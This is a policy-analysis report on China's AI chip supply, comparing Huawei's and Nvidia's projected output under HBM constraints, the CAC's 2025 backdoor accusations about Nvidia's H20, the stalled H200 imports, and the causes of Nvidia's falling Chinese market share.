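In this model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as its rivals take more. It also gets everything XMC makes.

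The wafer figures are for the end of each year, so average output during the year is lower, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by three quarters, from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

By 2028 Huawei could be making around 1 million H100-equivalents a year this way, while Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than twenty times as many as Huawei throughout 2026–2028. Huawei would make fewer if it ran short of processors or packaging before memory.

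Smuggling could change the 2028 figure more than anything else. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that implausible, because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per GB. At the Shenzhen price it would cost over $400 billion.

Epoch AI also makes a rougher estimate for 2030, using deliberately generous assumptions. It assumes that Chinese companies will process 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and use 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei's chips will keep doubling in performance with each generation. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The estimate depends on the Ascend 980, a chip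 for which Huawei has published no specifications.

### Why the bottleneck moves from memory to the chip

The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output of computing power is the product of two smaller gaps, one in how much usable HBM each company has after manufacturing losses and the other in how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. The table gives Nvidia's advantage in each, assuming that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

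| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT and XMC expand quickly from a tiny base and waste less of what they make. Meanwhile, Nvidia moves to Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to have about 19 times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. By 2028, extra memory adds less to Huawei's computing power because each gigabyte is paired with a much weaker processor than Nvidia's.

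The ninefold figure depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in each Rubin Ultra chip, which it hasn't decided. Early reports said the chip would have 1 TB, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If each chip used more, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same HBM supply, and its lead over Huawei would be smaller.

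Huawei could also put more processing power beside each gigabyte. It would then need more wafers from SMIC, which could become the new bottleneck.

This changes which export controls matter most for allied governments. Restrictions on HBM hold back Huawei's output most in the next two years. After that, more of the gap comes from SMIC's older manufacturing process, which the ban on selling EUV machines to China keeps in place.

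Huawei plans to quadruple chip performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process would contribute only a factor of about 1.2, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's B300 is already 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects the lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations also projects a 17-fold lead for 2027, up from about five times when the 910C was Huawei's best chip. Both comparisons use the companies' announced specifications, not independent tests. The 970 should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024.

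Huawei has brought the 960DT's launch forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), but it also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. The 960PR follows in the third quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). Launching the 960DT earlier could narrow the performance gap for part of 2027, but it wouldn't give Huawei any more memory.

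### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship about 1.4% of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with roughly 0.5% and 1% of Nvidia's total computing power.

Across the industry, memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei less far behind in bandwidth. By the same measure, all 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, including those with foreign or ordinary memory, would give Huawei a little over 5% of Nvidia's bandwidth. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to design custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard, and think this could remove the bandwidth disadvantage.

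Weaker software reduces the computing power developers can get from Chinese chips. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip, depending on the program that ran the model. A difference that large suggests how much performance Huawei could lose through CANN, its less mature software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI still expects developers to train on Chinese chips, at extra cost, when they can't get Western ones.

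The measure also leaves out Huawei's very large linked systems. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 that use its 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, together they contain more than 384,000, well within Epoch AI's production estimates.

Huawei's next system has 8,192 chips, arranged in eight groups of 16 racks with 64 chips per rack. Huawei advertises a connection speed for each chip similar to that of Nvidia's current racks, but Huawei's figure is only the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once.

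Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because they divide their work among many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so they can spread across thousands of chips that exchange very short messages. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well its system handles other work. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the real performance gap but sees too little evidence to assume that it closes the gap.

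### Why other forecasts differ

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate. They expected output to fall in 2026 because they thought Huawei would have little foreign memory left and CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910C chips.

Their estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could supply is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Nearly all the difference comes from the 950PR, which needs no scarce HBM, and from what remains of the stockpile. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei partly addressed that objection by using the 950PR for the work that needs the least memory bandwidth.

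They also estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. At 0.79 H100-equivalents each, that would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. They reasoned that SMIC would have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000. If they are right, the memory shortage is keeping Huawei's production to less than a quarter of what it could otherwise be.

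Forecasters also disagree about how far behind Chinese memory is. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, puts China one generation behind on HBM, while Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Futurum counts from the first shipments of a new type of memory, and CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But Huawei's output depends on how many working stacks CXMT can deliver, and a first shipment is weak evidence of that.

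CXMT planned in late October to start full production of HBM3E even though as little as 20% of its output was usable, according to two people cited by Reuters in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and says production would begin within two months. Wang and colleagues had assumed a similar yield, 25%, for HBM3, which is older and easier to make.

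But memory from this production line can't appear in an Ascend before spring 2027, because there is a five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would have to use HBM that CXMT and XMC made earlier. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, so the estimate for Chinese HBM looks too high. Removing all 240,000 chips would barely change the overall picture, lowering Huawei's total to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output.

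### Cambricon and the other designers

Estimates for Huawei's Chinese rivals are much less detailed. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year, to 100,000 chips, a source told Reuters.

In its smuggling calculation, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies about 80% of the computing power produced by Chinese chip designers. If so, the other designers add about 220,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the Chinese total to 1.1 million.

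Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips is hard to fit into that total. If each chip were worth half an H100, they would come to 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Huawei's rivals together are projected to make. Cambricon would also be short of memory. In Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's rivals get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026, enough for only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the 950DT. To reach its target, Cambricon would need a lot of foreign memory or chips that use much less memory.

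### What the forecasts mean for coverage

With only Nvidia and Huawei in the calculation, coverage of new chips in 2026 is

23 / (23 + 0.88) ≈ 96%.

The other scenarios give a wider range. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Scenario | Nvidia | Huawei | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 23 | 0.88 | 96% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 23 | 0.12 | 99.5% |
| 2026, unlimited HBM (Patel and colleagues) | 23 | 4 | 85% |
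| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |
| 2028, heavy smuggling | about 100 | 11 | 90% |
| 2030, optimistic for China, with Nvidia still at its 2028 level | about 100 | 12–18 | 85–89% |

This calculation leaves out several things:

- **Other bound suppliers.** Google, Amazon and AMD also have large numbers of AI chips made by TSMC, and including them would raise coverage.
- **Other Chinese designers.** Raising the unbound total to 1.1 million lowers the first figure to 95.4%.
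- **Chips already in use.** The calculation covers one year's production and says nothing about the chips that data centres bought earlier.
- **Who has the chips.** A smuggled Nvidia chip still counts as coming from a bound supplier, even if no regulator can find it.

None of these is likely to change the result for 2026, which is that a rule would cover most new AI computing power through the suppliers it binds. Huawei's output would have to roughly triple before the share covered fell to 90%.

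### One large training run

The chips outside coverage may still be enough to train one powerful model. The number of operations in a training run is

chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% utilisation would therefore perform

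100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. The example run exceeds both thresholds.

The example training run would still be much smaller than the largest runs today. Training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations or so. If the computing power used in the largest runs has kept doubling every six months since then, the largest would now use about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times as many as the example.

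DeepSeek may soon have a cluster of nearly this size. *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the company is ordering 160,000 950DT chips for one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would equal about 81,000 H100s and could perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at the same utilisation. If poor software halved the utilisation, the run would fall just below California's threshold. The order is also half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery could take a long time.

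Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes far fewer chips. One of Huawei's planned 8,192-chip systems, equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, would reach it in a little over three months.

Huawei can't supply many clusters as large as the one in the example. The 950PR's slow memory makes it poorly suited to training, and the other chips expected in 2026 add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five such clusters if nobody used the chips for anything else.

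## What did Chinese regulators do about Nvidia's H20 chip?

Chinese companies can't get enough AI chips, but in the summer of 2025 their government began steering them away from the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, demanded that Nvidia explain whether outsiders could track the chip or shut it down, but published no evidence that anyone could. Over the following months Chinese officials acted against other Nvidia products, and in 2026 they held up imports of the much stronger H200.

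### A chip made to fit American rules

Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023, after the US government had barred it from selling more advanced chips to China, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes the H20 as a slimmed-down H100. Nvidia mainly cut the arithmetic speed, which the US limits measured, to about 15% of the H100's. The H20's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is higher than the H100's and equal to what Huawei now advertises for the 950DT. This makes the H20 poor for training large models but good for running them.

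In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 sales. It relented in mid-July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the news during a visit to Beijing. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). It soon ordered 300,000 from TSMC, according to *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), an analyst's newsletter.

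The decision had critics in both countries. In Washington, Senate Democrats complained that the H20 gave China capabilities its own chips couldn't provide, and the Republican chair of the House committee on China wanted the ban restored. In Beijing, the Ministry of State Security warned on July 21 that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden ways for someone other than the owner to get in. It suggested people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems instead.

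### The summons of July 31

Ten days after that warning, the CAC called in Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's short public statement, which made three claims:

- Serious security problems with Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light.
- American lawmakers had called for advanced chips exported from the United States to have tracking and location functions.
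- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" was already mature.

The CAC then required Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold in China and to submit supporting documents.

The regulator's statement named no expert, described no vulnerability, and did not say that anyone had ever located or disabled an H20. The official English version was worded more cautiously than the Chinese one. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says Nvidia's chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks, whereas the translations of the Chinese text describe the problems as already exposed.

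The claim about American lawmakers was accurate, but they had only proposed tracking, and no American rule required Nvidia to put it in any chip. Tang reports that the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, hadn't moved through Congress by the time of the summons. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before, recommended only that officials "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features".

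The claim about mature technology is harder to judge, because a company can have a technology without having put it in a particular product. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, suggests one possible source for the claim. It quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, as saying that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Foster's remark supports the part of the claim about tracking, but the article includes nothing comparable about remote shutdown.

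The CAC cited three laws without saying which articles it was using. Geopolitechs identifies the provisions that let officials summon a company over significant risks:

| Law | Article | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 56 | network security |
| Data Security Law | 44 | data processing |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 64 | handling of personal information |

A summons isn't itself a penalty under Chinese law. If Nvidia had then refused to fix a security defect, the likely fine would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company and 100,000 yuan for a responsible individual.

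A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat to Nvidia. The CAC opened a review of the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of them. The CAC stopped short of opening a review of Nvidia in July 2025, but Chinese buyers knew about the Micron ruling and its effects.

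Chen read the summons as a political signal, aimed mostly at a Chinese audience. People close to the CAC told Chen that officials worried the United States might someday threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. That worry is easier to defend than the claim that the H20 already had a backdoor. Chen also wrongly expected H20 sales to stay strong.

### Nvidia's denial

On the day of the summons, Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued this at greater length on August 5 in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* connects the post to the summons, but Reber was also addressing Americans who wanted the government to require chips to have such functions.

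Reber argues mainly that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security layers several protections, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Someone who gained control of a kill switch could bypass them all. Nvidia's processors are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the damage could go far beyond AI.

His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government read them using stored keys. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

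Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Reber rejects the comparison because the phone's owner chooses to turn those features on. He accepts monitoring and diagnostic software when the customer knows about it and consents.

These are good arguments against a secret or permanent off switch. They are weaker against location verification, which the post doesn't discuss separately, because a government could require it openly and it can't stop a chip from working. The post also can't settle whether the H20 has a backdoor, since a buyer who distrusts Nvidia has little reason to take Nvidia's word. Still, Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to avoid a backdoor, because it could lose customers everywhere if one were discovered.

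### What the chips are known to do

Nvidia's data-centre chips do have functions that someone could use to build a tracking system. Nvidia documents three of them openly.

**Signed identity** is the secret-key signature that location verification would rely on. Nvidia's certificate lets the recipient confirm that a genuine chip made it.

In **remote attestation**, the chip uses that identity to sign a description of the firmware it is running, and a distant computer compares that description with the approved version. Customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre can use this to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

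**Telemetry** covers measurements such as temperature, power use, memory errors and how busy the chip is. Data-centre operators collect these with monitoring software to spot failing hardware.

None of these functions locates or stops a chip by itself. A data-centre processor has no satellite receiver or radio. It communicates through a server and a network that its owner controls, so the owner could prevent remote location checks by keeping the server off the internet. Any secret reports would have to leave through the same network, where the owner could look for them.

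Disabling a chip remotely would need a further mechanism, such as a licence that expires or firmware that responds to a stop command. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company could in principle write an update that made them stop working, perhaps under orders from the US government. The owner would still have to install it. This fits the future threat that Chen's contacts described, but the same is true of most complex equipment that depends on a foreign company's updates.

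Nvidia has since shown that location checks are practical. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly by timing the chip's replies to Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, the generation after the H20's. The software supports the CAC's point about the maturity of tracking technology, but it doesn't show that H20s were secretly reporting their location.

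Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, to catch buyers diverting them to China. Officials put the devices in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, so the tracking is not evidence of what the chips themselves can do.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia has the technology to check a chip's location | Strong, especially since December 2025 |
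| H20s secretly report their location | None produced by the CAC |
| Someone other than the owner can shut down an H20 | None produced by the CAC |
| American law required tracking in July 2025 | False; lawmakers had only proposed it |

Neither the CAC nor anyone else appears to have publicly demonstrated covert tracking or remote disabling in an H20. A researcher could prove that a backdoor exists by using it once, but nobody can inspect every circuit and line of firmware in a modern processor to rule one out. Nvidia could have given the CAC every document it asked for and still not have removed all doubt.

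### From questions to restrictions

State media took up the accusation at once. On August 1 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said in a commentary that Nvidia had to provide convincing proof of security to win back trust. On August 10 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not advanced, environmentally friendly, or safe, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it.

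Officials were giving companies similar advice in private. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that officials sent notices to a range of firms over several weeks discouraging use of the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state-owned or private companies. Because this was guidance rather than a published ban, companies that wanted H20s had to guess how much trouble a purchase might cause.

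In the same month, Trump said that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for export licences. In November 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that H20 sales for the previous quarter were only about $50 million and that large orders had never materialised. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

By then Chinese officials had moved beyond the H20:

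- **September 2025.** The CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China, and to cancel their orders, the *Financial Times* reported. That was a firmer instruction than the earlier advice on the H20. In the same week China's market regulator said that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of competition law over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.
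- **October 2025.** Customs officers began stricter checks on chip shipments at major ports, according to the *Financial Times*. They first looked for the Nvidia products made for China, then widened the search to all advanced chips whose sale might break American export rules. The checks therefore hit smugglers as well as legal importers.
- **November 2025.** The government told new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion.

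The data-centre rule went furthest because it applied to foreign AI chips whatever their functions. Even if Nvidia had proved that the H20 had no backdoors, new state-funded data centres still couldn't have used it.

Nearly everything known about these later steps comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The July summons is much better documented because the CAC announced it. Nvidia's sales figures confirm that H20 purchases collapsed, but they don't show how much each instruction contributed.

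### The H200: approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The H200's peak arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's.

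In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The arrangement routed the chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. US officials approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

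By the time Huang won permission to sell, the Chinese government had switched to promoting domestic chips (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though more buyers had received American licences (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they might get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to consider Chinese processors first for running finished models. This division suits the chips each supplier offers, because the H200 is particularly useful for training, partly thanks to Nvidia's software, while Huawei's most plentiful chip, the 950PR, is poorly suited to it.

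ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Chinese officials were granting import permission case by case. The American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice, those chips had to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

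By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small numbers had entered mainland China by indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

If the count is right, the H200s that Chinese officials were holding back in Hong Kong amounted to roughly two-thirds of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent.

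Meanwhile, H200s were scarce on the mainland, and by the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000), around three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that many Chinese companies would have bought H200s if their government had let them.

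### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's Colette Kress said that the company was no longer sending licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, spoke only in general terms about national security changing the company's markets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The stockpile suggests that customers had little use for more chips they couldn't bring into the mainland, which would explain the halt, but no company or government has confirmed this.

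The $2.4 billion in sales also seems too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. It would come to only $4,000 per chip, compared with about $37,000 based on server prices a year earlier. Nvidia may have sold most of the stockpiled chips in other quarters, or may not yet have counted them as sales. Otherwise the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

Losing these sales won't hurt Nvidia much in the short run. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

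### What Nvidia still sells in China

The RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations, is one of the most powerful Nvidia products still available to Chinese buyers. It complies with American export limits and is much weaker than Nvidia's best data-centre chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million in total.

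Nvidia can't fill most of the Chinese orders. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5–10% of what they had requested, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards if that share applied to every Chinese order. Another source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. A later report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1%, or about 60,000 cards.

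The figure of 6 million probably overstates demand, because customers who expect to receive only a fraction of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Even the cards that Nvidia does make could be held up at the border. The RTX Pro 6000D also complied with American rules, but the CAC still told companies to cancel their orders for it.

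## Did fear of tracking cause China's move away from Nvidia?

Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market, but its share began falling well before July 2025, when the CAC suggested that outsiders could track or disable Nvidia's chips. The effect of the accusation is hard to isolate because Washington was restricting sales and Beijing was promoting domestic suppliers at the time. The timing offers some evidence, as does the fact that many Chinese companies kept paying high prices for Nvidia chips.

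### How far Nvidia's share fell

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls, in an interview quoted by ABC News. He uses the figure to argue that the controls were costly, so he has a reason to choose a high one. The brokerage Bernstein estimates Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and early this year it forecast 8% for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

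Estimates of Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2026 vary widely. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those shares for the first half of the year, citing the market research firm IDC. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero. In September Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, but admitted that market data were hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

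| Who | Period | What the figure covers | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | first half of 2026 | AI chips shipped in China | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | China's AI chip market | 8% | about 50% |
| TrendForce | 2026, forecast | AI servers | 21% for all foreign suppliers | no figure |
| Huang | May 2026 | Nvidia's official sales | zero | no figure |
| Xu | September 2026 | sales data gathered by Huawei | behind Huawei | ahead of Nvidia |

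Huang's zero and IDC's 34% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Nvidia had officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included banned chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The 678,000 could include smuggled chips, workstation cards or stock that distributors bought earlier.

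Licensed H200 sales are too small to explain that number. ServerNews says they made up less than 1% of the $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in July. That is less than $890 million, or fewer than about 24,000 chips at $37,000 each, the price implied by server prices a year earlier.

Nvidia's revenue forecasts can also understate its sales in China. In August the company assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China for the next quarter, then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the same assumption for the current quarter. The assumption is a cautious one made for planning, and actual sales could again be higher.

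Analysts also disagree about past market shares. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports IDC's estimate that Chinese companies had nearly 41% of the market in 2025, which leaves about 59% for foreign ones. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reports that TrendForce put the foreign share that year at only 34%. The direction is clear in every series, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. A share of chips shipped also counts a workstation card the same as a B300, so it may differ greatly from the share of computing power.

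*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers' AI chip share had passed 50% by July 2026, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

### Five possible causes

Five explanations could account for the decline. Several may be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
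|---|---|
| American denial controls | Sales fall when Washington tightens its rules and recover when it relaxes them. |
| Chinese self-reliance policy | Beijing discourages foreign chips of every kind, whatever functions they have. |
| Bargaining with Washington | Beijing eases its restrictions in return for American concessions. |
| Price and performance | Companies switch without official pressure and won't pay extra for Nvidia chips. |
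| Fear of tracking or shutdown | The move follows the claims about tracking and is strongest for the chips under suspicion. Buyers avoid those chips even when they can get them. |

### What happened before the accusation

China's search for alternatives began long before the dispute over the H20. Huawei launched the Ascend line in 2018, and American sanctions stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, according to a Caixin Global timeline (2025). If Huang's and Bernstein's figures are comparable, Nvidia had lost 29 percentage points of market share by 2024. Fear of tracking may have existed in private by then, but the CAC had not yet publicly raised it with Nvidia.

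American export controls explain this period well. They kept Nvidia from selling its best chips in China and left it with weaker versions made for that market. By early 2024, Chinese companies no longer considered those versions much better than cheaper domestic chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gordon (2024). Price and performance mattered too, but mainly because the controls had made Nvidia's products worse.

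Washington then blocked even the H20 in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia recorded no chip sales to China in the quarter that ended in late July, just before the summons. Cambricon's revenue had grown about 44-fold, from a small base, in the first half of the year. That growth came before the CAC's accusation, so it could not have been a response to it.

The H20 ban may also have set off the later Chinese campaign. According to ServerNews, the ban alarmed Beijing, which began pushing companies towards domestic chips while Nvidia waited for permission to sell again. If so, Chinese officials were reacting to a foreign government cutting off a supplier, and would have had reason to favour domestic chips even if nobody had mentioned tracking.

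Total shipments didn't collapse right after the summons either. IDC's figures imply that about 1.2 million Nvidia chips reached China in the first half of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports 2.2 million for the whole year, which would leave about 1 million for the second half. The two counts come from different firms, but they probably cover similar products, because the annual table gives Nvidia and AMD a combined 59% share, the same as IDC gives foreign suppliers. If so, Chinese companies bought other Nvidia chips even though large H20 orders never came.

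Export controls explain much less of China's move away from Nvidia after December 2025. Washington licensed H200 sales, but Beijing held up most of the imports. If American restrictions had been the only obstacle, sales should have recovered. Washington continued to ban Blackwell chips, however, so export controls still account for some of the business Nvidia was losing.

### Which chips Beijing discouraged

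In September 2025 the CAC told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip it had not named in the summons. This suggests that tracking was not the Chinese government's main worry, since it could have concentrated on the products it suspected. The evidence is imperfect, because the summons had also referred to security problems with Nvidia's computing chips in general.

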